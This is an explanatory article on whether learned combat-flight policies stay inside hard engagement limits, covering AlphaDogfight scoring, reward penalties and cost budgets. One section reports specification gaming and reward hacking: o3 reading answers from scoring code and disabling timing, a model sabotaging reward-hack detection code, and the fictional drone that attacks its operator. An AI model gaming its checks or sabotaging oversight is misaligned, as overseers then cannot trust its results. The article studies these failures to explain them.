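# Whether learned combat control policies stay inside hard engagement limits

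## Learned policies and hard limits

A learned combat control policy is a neural network that flies an aircraft in a fight and learned to do so through practice, mostly in simulation. Ordinary autopilots follow rules that engineers wrote. The US defence research agency DARPA launched Air Combat Evolution, a programme on learned policies, in 2019. Its first problem was the dogfight, a close-range duel between fighters. According to DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), the agency chose dogfights because they have a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and because new human pilots earn trust in them. Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, wanted pilots to trust the software with "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors" before the fights became harder.

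Progress on flying was quick. In August 2020 one of these networks beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil in a simulator. DARPA (2026) reported that by July 2026 AI software was flying modified F-16s with a pilot in the cockpit. According to *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), two uncrewed FQ-44A jets flew coordinated combat manoeuvres under AI software in October 2026. Keeping the policies "bounded", in Javorsek's word, has proved harder. Fighters operate inside preset limits on how close they may come to another aircraft, where they may go and what they may shoot at, and a policy can break these limits even if it wins every fight.

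### How a policy learns to fight

Lockheed Martin's entry in the AlphaDogfight Trials, the simulated tournament that opened DARPA's programme, is a good specimen, because Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, published its workings. It controlled one simulated F-16 against another. Fifty times per simulated second it received an observation: its own position, speed, attitude, fuel and thrust, plus the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health. Each time it returned an action, meaning settings for the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle. The function that turns the one into the other is the policy. (Inside, Lockheed's entry had three flying policies and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second.)

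Training adds a number, the reward. In the tournament an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent sat inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of $d$ feet the damage per second was

$$\frac{3000-d}{2500},$$

which is zero at 3,000 feet, rises to 1 at 500 feet, and drops back to zero any closer. Reinforcement learning is trial and error on such a score. The policy acts, the simulator returns the new situation and a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network so that actions which led to more total reward become more likely. Nobody shows the network how to turn.

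An agent early in training rarely points its nose at the opponent, so it learns almost nothing from the raw score. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for getting behind the opponent and pointing at it, and penalties for flying too low, a technique called reward shaping. DeMay, White and colleagues, who built the tournament's simulator at Johns Hopkins University, warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) that reward shaping is prone to encouraging unintended behaviour.

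Simulation makes the method practical because it runs faster than real time and a crash destroys no aircraft. Lockheed's flying policies still took up to a month each to train. *AI Versus Ace* reports that the tournament's winner, from the small company Heron Systems, had flown 4 billion simulated dogfights. Heron's network could not learn during its match against the human pilot, while the pilot, DIGIT reported, changed tactics from one fight to the next and survived longer each time. Freezing a network before use prevents that kind of adaptation, but it also means that the network testers examined is the one that flies.

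### Hard limits and soft limits

A hard limit is a condition that the system must never break, whatever it would gain. Breaking a soft limit carries a penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh. A violation is any moment when the real aircraft is outside a limit, whether or not its sensors detect it.

Lockheed's work contains one limit in both forms. The tournament had a "hard deck" at 1,000 feet, and an aircraft that went below it lost the fight on the spot. For training, Pope and colleagues also expressed low flying as a penalty at each step:

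$$r_{\text{deck}} = -4\left[1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-(h-1300)/20}}\right],$$

where $h$ is height in feet. At 1,400 feet the penalty is about 0.03, at 1,300 it is 2, and from 1,200 downwards it stays close to 4. Two of the three flying policies could earn about 3 per step for a good firing position. Leaving the other terms aside, ten steps at 1,200 feet cost 40, and if they set up twenty steps of firing they bring in 60. On those numbers the dip pays. The formula also charges practically the same at 1,001 feet as at 999, so only the loss of the fight marks the actual line.

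To the learning algorithm, losing the fight is also a penalty, though a large one. Hard limits in *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of game scenarios for testing safe behaviour, work the same way. In one scenario the player collects weapons up to a carrying capacity. Under the soft version of the limit, an overloaded player slows down; under the hard version, it drops everything and has to start collecting again. Training on the hard version strongly discourages a policy from exceeding capacity, but nothing prevents it from doing so.

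There is a more formal way to draw the distinction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates safety requirements into expected, probabilistic and state-wise ones. Applied to the distance $d_t$ between two aircraft at time $t$, with a minimum of 500 feet, they come out as follows:

- Expected: the average time spent closer than 500 feet, per fight, stays under some budget.
- Probabilistic: the chance that $d_t$ falls below 500 feet at any point in a fight stays under, say, 1 per cent.
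- State-wise: $d_t \ge 500$ at every moment of every fight.

Only the state-wise version is a hard limit, because a low average can hide a serious violation. A policy that keeps its distance in 99 fights and spends ten seconds too close in the hundredth averages only a tenth of a second too close per fight.

Choosing which limits to make hard is partly a matter of judgement. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard limits for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision, because enforcing them requires an accurate model of the vehicle and makes its behaviour more cautious. A limit can stay soft if breaking it means only a minor overshoot in speed. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) treats physical failure as the hard limit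 and its operating ranges for altitude and speed as soft. That division suits a test vehicle better than a fighter, because a fighter may also have to stay within a border that is a hard limit by law or a commander's order, even though crossing it has no effect on how the aircraft flies.

### The limits in an engagement

Two of the relevant limits, minimum separation between aircraft and minimum altitude, are already in pilots' training rules, the safety rules for practice combat. For American crews, these are in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022). The manual requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart during air-to-air manoeuvring. The minimum rises to 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather, or when bombers or tankers take part, and to 1,500 feet in one type of night exercise. Fights with no restriction on manoeuvre must stay at least 5,000 feet above the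 ground, while a more restricted low-altitude category allows fighting down to 300 feet over land and 1,000 feet over water.

The others concern the use of weapons: a geographic boundary, a time window, a permitted class of target, and consent to fire. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the draft text of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, proposes similar limits. It would have states restrict a weapon's autonomous operation by type of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. It would also forbid systems from significantly changing their mission parameters through real-time machine learning without human intervention.

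Consent to fire differs from the other limits because a person can give or withhold it during the mission. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes a live missile shot by an uncrewed YFQ-44A and states that only a human operator decides whether to release a weapon.

Two of these limits will serve as running examples. One is the 500-foot minimum separation, without its exceptions. It is difficult because it depends on two aircraft and the policy controls only one of them. It is also the distance at which AlphaDogfight scoring awarded the most damage.

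The other is a no-entry zone with a straight edge. Let $x$ be the aircraft's distance from the edge, positive on the permitted side; the limit is $x \ge 0$ at all times. The zone does not move, but a check on $x$ alone still comes too late. An aircraft that flies straight at the edge at speed $v$, and can turn with sideways acceleration $a$, needs a distance of $v^2/a$ to turn parallel to the edge. At 800 feet per second and five times the acceleration of gravity, that is about 4,000 feet. If the aircraft is 3,000 feet out and still pointing at the zone, it is within the limit but can no longer turn away in time.

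### Three questions inside the word "respect"

An engineer who reports that a policy respects its limits may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

1. Does the policy alone stay inside the limit?
2. Does the policy together with a safety filter, a separate component that checks its actions and replaces unsafe ones, stay inside?
3. Does the limit as coded match what the commander meant?

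The sections below answer each in turn.

When nothing else enforces a hard limit, only training keeps a learned policy inside it. Pope and colleagues found that although each of Lockheed's three flying policies had learned to avoid the hard deck, switching between them could still bring the aircraft too low. They therefore gave the policy that did the switching its own hard-deck penalty.

If a safety filter catches a network's dangerous commands, the network itself does not have to be proved safe. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combines a network with a filter in a simulation of the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The network, trained by reinforcement learning, flies the aircraft, and the filter alters its commands when they would lead to a collision or across a boundary. Success in this simulation is weak evidence about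 the network alone, which might fly straight through the boundary with the filter off.

Neither kind of success helps if the code contains the wrong limit. Suppose a commander wants no fighting beyond the edge of the no-entry zone, and a programmer writes $x \ge 0$ for the aircraft's position. The aircraft can stop just short of the edge, fire a missile across it, and still comply with the coded limit. The 500-foot rule has a similar gap, because in the Air Force manual it comes with duties that no single distance captures. For example, an attacker who loses sight of the defender must manoeuvre away from the defender's last known position.

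### Authority given in advance

Limits matter more when nobody can intervene. The pilots aboard DARPA's F-16s can take back control with a switch, which protects against many faults but is a poor safeguard against a breach of minimum separation. Two fighters closing at 1,000 feet per second go from 3,000 feet apart to 500 in two and a half seconds. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot to use the switch, and jamming or distance may cut it off from its operators on the ground.

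A commander who authorises fire under those conditions is deciding about situations that have not arisen yet. Only the limits define which situations the decision covers, for example this area, the next forty minutes and this type of aircraft. That is why the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), ties engagements to a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If the aircraft shoots outside those limits, it has used force that nobody authorised. Requiring human consent to each shot reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the U.S. Air Force account of the YFQ-44A test, General Dale White describes aircraft that carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters", so an operator who consents to a shot still relies on the parameters to hold.

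### What "reliably" requires

That kind of reliance requires a known violation rate, which a demonstration does not provide. In September 2024 a safety filter called Guardrails flew on the real X-62A with a human pilot giving the commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports success at all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. This is a good result for a filter in real flight, but with 14 successes in 14 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because $0.81^{14}$ is about 0.05. That calculation also assumes the test points were random samples of what the aircraft will meet, when in fact engineers picked them.

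The rate also needs a unit, because a violation rate that is very low per action can be high over many fights. At 50 actions per second, a five-minute fight, the longest the AlphaDogfight rules allowed, contains 15,000 actions. If each action had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a violation, about 1.5 per cent of fights would include at least one, and the chance of at least one violation in a hundred fights would be 78 per cent.

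A measured violation rate applies only to the opponents, sensors and type of chip used in the test, unless someone shows that it carries over to others. Lockheed's policies received observations free of sensor noise, which no real aircraft does. Pope and colleagues took an opponent that forced many deck hits as a sign that their system needed better low-altitude tactics. More surprisingly, the same frozen network, given the same inputs on a different model of graphics processor, produced outputs that differed by roughly one part in a million. These differences compounded 50 times a second and were sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss, until the team cut the numbers to fewer decimal places.

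## Limits missing from the score or badly stated

Heron Systems' policy won the AlphaDogfight Trials mostly by flying straight at its opponents and firing, and some of its passes came within 100 feet of a collision. A human pilot who flew like that in a practice fight would break at least two Air Force training rules. This doesn't show that the policy disobeyed a limit, because training can only teach a policy to avoid what it penalizes, and the contest may never have penalized these passes.

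### How the trials worked

DARPA picked eight teams from the proposals it received: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. Heron had just 30 employees, according to Trevithick (2020), in *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*. All eight used the same simulator. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built it around JSBSim, an open-source program that computes an aircraft's motion from its control settings and the forces on it. Pope and colleagues considered the simulator unusually realistic for research on learned dogfighting, where most earlier projects had either let the policy choose from ready-made manoeuvres or simplified the physics.

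The simulation modelled flight more realistically than it modelled what a pilot can know. Every policy received exact data on both aircraft, so it could never lose sight of its opponent. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect state information among the unrealistic features that helped the top teams beat humans. APL tried to narrow the gap by giving the human pilot similar data through a virtual-reality headset, but the pilot still had to look at the display and interpret it.

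APL also supplied practice opponents of rising difficulty. "Zombie" flew straight and level like a cruise missile. "BUD FSM" chose scripted responses based on the state of the fight, at about the level of a novice pilot. The strongest, AlphaMav0, learned through self-play, fighting frozen earlier versions of itself and meeting the skilled ones more often than the weak ones. Once it won a large enough share of its fights, APL's software added a frozen copy of it to the pool of opponents and continued training. Lockheed similarly trained its policy against thirty other opponents and itself, with more fights against whichever opponents were beating it.

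Self-play is good at exposing tactical weaknesses, because a later version of the policy will exploit them, but it is poor at exposing a missing safety rule. Both aircraft learn from the same score, so if that score doesn't penalize near misses, neither has an incentive to give way, however many fights they play.

The teams flew against APL's opponents in simulated F-15s in November 2019 and simulated F-16s in January 2020. They fought one another in May and in the final, held online on 18–20 August 2020. On the last day, Lockheed beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, Heron beat Aurora by 17 to 2, and Heron then beat Lockheed by 16 to 4. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Heron against other computers.

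Heron's human opponent, known only by his call sign, Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. He lost all five fights without firing a shot. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's policy also beat a graduate of the same course five to nil.

### The head-on attacks

Heron's policy usually turned towards its opponent at once, fired as the two aircraft closed, and veered off at the last moment. DeMay and colleagues attribute its wins over Banger to quick kills at the merge, the point where two fighters first pass each other. Benjamin Bell, a machine learning engineer at Heron, told Aviation Today that the network's command rate was part of the explanation. It issued about ten commands a second, while most competitors seemed to issue fifty. The slower rate made the flying smoother and meant the network had to line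 up a shot whose path would hold for the next few seconds.

A U.S. Air Force instruction issued in July 2020, six weeks before the AlphaDogfight contest, required pilots in training to break off any gun attack at more than 135 degrees of aspect inside 9,000 feet. Aspect is the angle between the target's tail and the attacker, so 180 degrees is head-on and the ban covers everything within 45 degrees of the target's nose. The instruction also required pilots to stay 500 feet away, and the manual that replaced it, U.S. Air Force (2022), keeps both limits. The gun in AlphaDogfight reached only 3,000 feet, so every head-on hit that counted took place at a range where a pilot in training has to stop shooting.

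Fighters often meet nose to nose in practice, and the instruction requires each pilot to clear to the right when they do. It bans shooting during the approach and passing too close. The Center for Public Integrity overstated the rule when it wrote that pilots normally may not face off directly at all.

Some arithmetic shows how badly the tactic and the 500-foot limit fit together. Suppose both aircraft fly at 800 feet per second, so that the gap closes at 1,600, and the opponent holds its course. An attacker that breaks away with sideways acceleration $a$ moves $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ off the line in $t$ seconds. The Next Web reported that Banger pulled up to nine times the force of gravity, which makes $a$ about 290 feet per second squared. To move 500 feet sideways then takes

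$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 500}{290}}\approx 1.86 \text{ seconds},$$

and in that time the gap shrinks by about 3,000 feet. That is the whole depth of the gun's reach, so an attacker that meant to keep 500 feet away would have to turn off before it could do any damage. If it holds on until 1,330 feet, it passes about 100 feet from its opponent. By then it has collected about 45 per cent of the damage available on a run all the way in to 500 feet. Under this scoring, a policy that respected the minimum separation would have had to give up the head-on attack almost entirely.

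Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that freedom from the training rules helped Heron's policy, and that Banger began the match by following those rules and only later tried to adapt. The early fights therefore compared a pilot flying under restrictions with a policy that had none, and part of the five-nil score reflects that disadvantage. The restrictions don't explain the whole score, because in the last fight Banger dropped his usual tactics, manoeuvred hard out of the plane of the attack, survived the early passes and still lost.

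### What the contest penalised

Pope and colleagues give a full description of the environment's scoring, which consisted of gun damage, the hard deck, and a 300-second time limit, after which an unfinished fight was a draw. The scoring had no term for minimum separation or for the angle of a gun attack, and a collision is not among the events that ended a fight. The gun did no damage inside 500 feet, so an aircraft that flew closer could not score but was not penalized.

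On that description, Heron's policy broke no limit that the contest had given it. The 500-foot rule was in an Air Force document, and the policy's human opponent followed it by habit, but the score didn't include it. The near misses are evidence that people left out a rule. They provide very little evidence about whether a trained policy would follow a rule that was part of the score.

The hard deck gives some evidence on that, because it was in both the contest rules and Lockheed's training rewards. Pope and colleagues tested thirteen versions of their system in 300 fights each, against three other policies of their own. All the flying policies had trained with a penalty for low flight. In total, 116 of the 3,900 fights, about 3 per cent, ended because one of the aircraft went through the deck. The version that Lockheed entered in the final never went through the deck in its 300 fights,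 but its true rate could still be up to 1 per cent.

So the policies mostly kept to the limit that counted toward the score and ignored the one that did not. The same results also give reason not to read too much into any single penalty. Lockheed trained one version of its top-level policy, which switches between the others, without a deck penalty. It went through the deck in 3 of 300 fights, the same number as each of three versions trained with the penalty. The flying policies underneath had penalties of their own, which may have been the main reason the aircraft stayed above the deck.

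Heron's policy never turned harder than a real F-16 can, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The policy did not have to learn this limit, because the simulated aircraft could not turn any harder whatever the network commanded.

### Limits that designers state badly

Lockheed did write a separation term into one of its three flying policies, and it shows how a limit can be present and still fail to cover the case that matters. The policy's job was to get behind the opponent and stay there. An early version had no such term; for the next one the team added a penalty for coming too close, with a midpoint at 800 feet, to stop it from overshooting its target. The penalty includes a factor that depends on aspect:

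$$1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-18(\bar\phi-1/2)}},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the aspect angle divided by 180 degrees. Directly behind the opponent the factor is practically 1 and the penalty applies in full. Head-on it is about 0.0001, and the penalty disappears. That suits its purpose, because overshooting is a problem for a pursuer. An engineer who saw a term called "too close" in the list of rewards might nevertheless assume that it kept the aircraft apart.

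The distance factor in the published formula also looks wrong. As printed, it makes the penalty almost 2 at 1,000 feet and almost zero at 600, the reverse of what the text describes. This is probably a misprint, since the policy performed well, and the code may have been correct. The only difference is a missing "1 −", but the same omission in the code would have mildly encouraged the policy to crowd the opponent instead of penalizing it for doing so.

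The other two flying policies, which Lockheed called shooters, had no separation term in their rewards. Those rewards also explain Lockheed's own head-on attacks. The pursuing policy earned reward for pointing at the opponent from behind, while the shooters earned it for pointing at the opponent from any direction. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters then learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Removing the preference for attacking from behind was enough to produce head-on attacks, without a specific reward for them.

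Hand-made rewards also changed the distance at which Lockheed's policies preferred to fire. Contest damage was greatest at 500 feet, but the reward for the more aggressive shooter peaked at about 1,200 feet and had almost vanished by 800. This gave the policy some incentive to fire from further out, but it did not act as a limit because the reward never became a penalty inside 800 feet.

DeMay and colleagues' warning about unintended behaviour applies to exactly this kind of hand-made reward. They also objected that a developer who writes part of the solution into the reward may keep the policy from finding a better one. To train their own opponents, they preferred curriculum learning, in which the policy starts on easy versions of the task and works up to the real one, with the plain contest score as its reward. This avoids odd incentives from extra terms but doesn't address omitted limits.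 It may even make those limits more likely to matter, because training on the contest score alone includes only the limits that the contest scores.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets a stated objective or rule while defeating its purpose. Many researchers call it reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. Whether Heron's attacks qualify depends on how one reads the contest's purpose. If it was to win simulated gunfights, the policy did what its designers wanted. But in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), programme manager Dan Javorsek said the aim was to show that a policy could learn basic fighter manoeuvres and so earn pilots' respect. A policy that ends most fights before the manoeuvring starts only partly meets that aim.

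The policy's close-range tactic benefited from two omissions in the simulation, the training rule on distance and the debris from a destroyed aircraft. Breaking the training rule can reasonably be defended, because the rule protects people during exercises and a pilot at war might accept the risk. But debris is a danger in war too. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a fighter that destroys its target at very close range can fly into the wreckage and lose its engine. The simulated fight stopped as soon as one aircraft's health reached zero, so the winner never met any debris.

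Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has collected examples of specification gaming since 2018, and had about 60 when she and her colleagues wrote *Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity* in 2020. Many involve a proxy, a quantity that designers measure because they cannot easily measure what they want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. In another, a policy playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and scored about 20 per cent higher than human players without finishing the race.

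A third case is closer to a sensor problem on an aircraft. People watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and rewarded it when it seemed to have grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping. Their judgement of the image was sound, but the image did not show whether the hand held the object.

Both running examples can fail in this way. The no-entry check uses an estimate of the aircraft's position, so if the estimate is off by 200 feet, the aircraft can be 200 feet inside the zone and still satisfy the check. The minimum-separation check can miss a violation because of its timing alone. At a closing speed of 1,600 feet per second and ten checks per second, the aircraft move 160 feet relative to each other between checks, so a pass at 495 feet can register as 501. The error is small, but training gives a policy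 that gains by flying close no incentive to avoid it, because the penalty depends only on the measured distance.

These failures need different fixes. Someone has to notice an omitted limit and write it down. A faulty proxy needs a better measurement, and more training against the existing one tends to make the problem worse. Loopholes in firing rules are a similar problem, although the hard part there is often finding anything measurable that corresponds to the rule.

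### Flaws in the simulator

A policy can also score well by exploiting an error in the simulation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by repeated variation and selection, includes one of the oldest examples. In the late 1990s, the Swedish computer scientist Robert Feldt was evolving a controller for an arresting system, which uses a cable to stop a landing aircraft. The score favoured low forces on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot.

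Evolution quickly produced controllers that seemed to stop even heavy bombers almost perfectly. Feldt found that they were braking with enormous force. The value for the force was too large for the memory set aside for it and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. In reality, the same controller would have torn the aircraft apart.

Feldt included a limit on force, and it measured the right quantity. The limit failed because the simulator miscalculated force at extreme values, which ordinary landings would never have reached. Optimisation is good at reaching such values. A search that keeps whatever scores best will keep a solution that depends on a bug as readily as a well-engineered one, and solutions that depend on bugs often score higher.

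Javorsek suspected something similar in AlphaDogfight. He noted some peculiar behaviour in the fights and said the policies might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered, The Next Web reported, but he did not identify an artefact. Known simplifications in the simulation explain a good deal of the behaviour without one. The simulated gun fired no shells, so damage built up from the moment the geometry was right, with no time of flight or scatter. This favours short shots at a target crossing or closing fast. Exact knowledge of the opponent's position also favours these shots, and it makes close passes survivable. At 1,600 feet per second, information a twentieth of a second old is wrong by 80 feet, which is most of the margin in a 100-foot pass.

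Correcting the simulator and seeing whether the behaviour survives helps distinguish exploitation of the simulator from a rule missing from the score. Feldt's solution would fail immediately with a larger number format. Heron's would probably become less accurate with real shells and noisy sensors, but head-on attacks would still score and near misses would still go unpenalised, because a more realistic simulator does not add the missing rule.

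### The drone that did not kill its operator

The most famous story of a military policy gaming its score is about an event that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary of his talk described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles, while a human operator had the final say on each strike. When the operator refused a strike, the drone could not earn the points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

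News media around the world reported this as a real simulation. The Air Force denied running one, and in early June the society published a correction from Hamilton. He said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

The thought experiment correctly shows that when trainers penalize one bad action, a policy can switch to an unpenalized action with the same effect. But it also assumes a simulator that few engineers would build by accident. For a policy to learn by trial and error to attack the operator or the tower, the simulation must include both as objects, let the drone's weapons hit them, and end the operator's refusals once they are destroyed. The policy must then fire on them during training, perhaps at random, and score higher as a result.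 The AlphaDogfight simulation contained only two aircraft and the ground, so a policy trained there could not have learned to attack its operator.

### What carries over from language models

Specification gaming is now easiest to study in language models that work as agents, writing and running code to complete tasks. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked OpenAI's o3 model for cheating on two sets of tasks. The model cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent) on general software tasks and in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 per cent) on research engineering tasks. METR thinks a likely reason for the gap is that the model could see the scoring code in the research engineering tasks.

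In one of those tasks, o3 was supposed to write a faster version of a program. Instead, it searched the running process for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled part of the timing so that its solution seemed to take almost no time. When METR asked o3 ten times whether behaviour of this kind matched what the user intended, it answered no all ten times.

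*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how learning to cheat during training affects the rest of a model's behaviour. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those cheats were possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. If the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not develop.

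OpenAI has since replaced o3 with several generations of newer models, so METR's percentages describe 2025 and are weak evidence of the rates today. Training practice has also changed. Anthropic has adopted the countermeasure in its own training to limit the damage from any reward hacking that its other defences miss.

The same basic mechanism applies to a flight policy. Training strengthens whatever raises the measured score, and a gap between the score and the intention becomes more dangerous as the search improves. METR's finding about visible scoring code also has a counterpart. A flight network never reads the code, but a policy that fights billions of practice rounds, as Heron's did, gets feedback so often that training can find gaps in the score by trial and error.

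The comparison does not extend to what happens inside the system. The o3 model could state that its solution was not what the user wanted, so it represented the user's intention in some form but did not follow it. Each of Lockheed's flying policies was a network with a single hidden layer, and none of its inputs carried the Air Force's rules. It makes no sense to ask whether such a network knew about the 500-foot limit and chose to ignore it, and it has no prompt in which an engineer could ask it to follow the rules. The wider misbehaviour in the Anthropic experiment has no close parallel either, since these networks only move an aircraft's controls and do no other work that they could sabotage.

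A frozen flight policy is in one respect easier to deal with than a language model, which can discover a loophole while it is working, reason about it and use it. The flight policy can still behave badly in situations that training never covered, but it cannot look for new loopholes. Any exploit it has learned is already in its weights and will show up whenever a simulated fight produces the right conditions. An engineer can therefore test for omitted limits before the first flight by logging quantities that the score ignores. For AlphaDogfight, logging the smallest distance between the two aircraft in each fight would have revealed the problem, and the simulator computed that distance at every step.

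The log only helps if somebody thinks of the limit, and pilots are more likely to do so than programmers. Once the limit has been named, the designers can either build it into the system around the policy, as DARPA's programme did before its real flights, or penalise violations in the reward and train the policy again.

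## Penalties and cost budgets in training

When designers add a penalty for breaking the 500-foot rule to the reward, the policy learns to keep the aircraft farther from its opponent, but the reward for damage still favors getting closer. The trained policy keeps the aircraft at the distance where these two effects balance, which is usually so close to the limit that small errors bring it within 500 feet.

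### Why the best permitted point is on the edge

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested a training method on a task that resembles the no-entry zone. A simulated robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but was supposed to stay in a strip narrower than the circle. The strip had no physical walls, so leaving it only added to the robot's cost. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of safety tests, includes a version of this task in which the best path runs along the edges of the strip.

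Mathematicians call a limit an active constraint when the best permitted solution lies exactly on it because crossing it would raise the score. The 500-foot minimum distance is active in a gunfight if damage keeps rising as the distance shrinks. A no-entry zone is inactive when the fight is ten miles away, and becomes active when the opponent flees toward the border.

No aircraft can hold an exact distance. If the limit is 500 feet and a policy aims to pass at exactly that distance with symmetrical errors, half its passes will violate the limit. The policy therefore needs a margin, and the size of the penalty determines how much margin is worth having.

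An invented example shows how this works. Suppose each extra foot of separation costs the policy 0.0002 in reward, which is what half a second of firing is worth per foot under the AlphaDogfight damage formula. (Unlike that formula, the example keeps rewarding closeness inside 500 feet.) The achieved separation varies around the aim $m$ along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 40 feet, and each pass inside 500 feet costs a penalty $p$. With $z=(m-500)/40$, the margin in standard deviations, and $\varphi$ for the height of the standard normal curve, the best aim satisfies

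$$\frac{p\,\varphi(z)}{40}=0.0002.$$

The left side is the penalty saved by aiming one foot further out, and the right side is the reward given up. Solving for $z$ gives these results:

| Penalty per violation | Best aim (feet) | Passes in violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 586 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 612 | 0.26% |
| 2 | 621 | 0.12% |
| 1,600 | 690 | 0.0001% |

Doubling the penalty from 1 to 2 adds less than ten feet of margin. Reducing violations to one in a million passes requires a penalty of about 1,600, and no finite penalty eliminates them, because each extra foot of margin lowers the reward by the same amount but reduces the expected penalty by less than the previous foot did.

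When the penalty $p$ falls below about 0.12, the share of passes on which the policy violates the limit jumps from about 3 per cent to practically all. At $p=0.1$, for example, a policy that flies right up to its opponent gains $500\times0.0002=0.1$ in reward and loses 0.1 to the penalty, so it breaks even. Keeping the best margin would lose about 0.018, so the policy does better by ignoring the limit.

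The margin is also sized only for the errors that occurred in training. If worse sensors or a more active opponent later increase the error spread from 40 to 60 feet, violations by the policy trained with $p=1$ rise from 0.26 to 3.1 per cent, because the frozen network does not widen the margin to compensate.

Designers can build in more margin by hand. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) adds offsets to the speed limits in its reward so that drones do not settle at the exact minimum or maximum. In the separation example, applying the penalty of 1 from 600 feet instead of 500 raises the best target distance to 712 feet. This lowers reward by 0.02 per pass and, if the normal curve holds that far out, cuts violations of the real limit to about six in a hundred million. That is a much better trade-off than raising the penalty, although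 it permanently gives up some permitted shots.

### Fixed penalties in practice

Researchers who train policies to keep civil aircraft apart must also choose how large a penalty to set for a violation. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) describes flight safety as an absolute requirement and a legal obligation, but scores a loss of separation at −0.5. The drone study applies a penalty of 1 for a near mid-air collision and removes both aircraft from the simulation.

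Whether a penalty is large depends on what else the policy can earn. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) gives −100 for violating the minimum distance, −10 for avoiding a violation but failing to return to the original path, and 100 for avoiding a violation and returning. Suppose an aircraft can either stay safely off its path or try to return, with a probability $q$ of a violation. Trying has an expected score of $100(1-q)-100q$, which is better than −10 whenever $q$ is below 0.55. Even with a penalty that looks severe, the policy would therefore score better on average by trying to return when a violation is slightly more likely than not. The aircraft may never face this exact choice, but the designer would have to work through the alternatives to know.

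Larger penalties can instead keep a policy from learning its task. Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on the circle task with fixed penalties. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot earned reward but far exceeded the limit. Raising the coefficient to 5 kept costs low, but the robot never learned to earn any reward. Early in training, a policy violates limits constantly, and if every attempt at the task brings a heavy penalty, it scores best by doing nothing.

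### Cost budgets

An engineer usually has a requirement, such as a maximum rate of violations, but doesn't know what penalty would produce it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody can check before training whether a given penalty matches a given safety requirement. The separation example has a formula relating the two only because it assumes the shape and width of the errors. Ray and colleagues propose stating the requirement directly and letting the training algorithm find the penalty.

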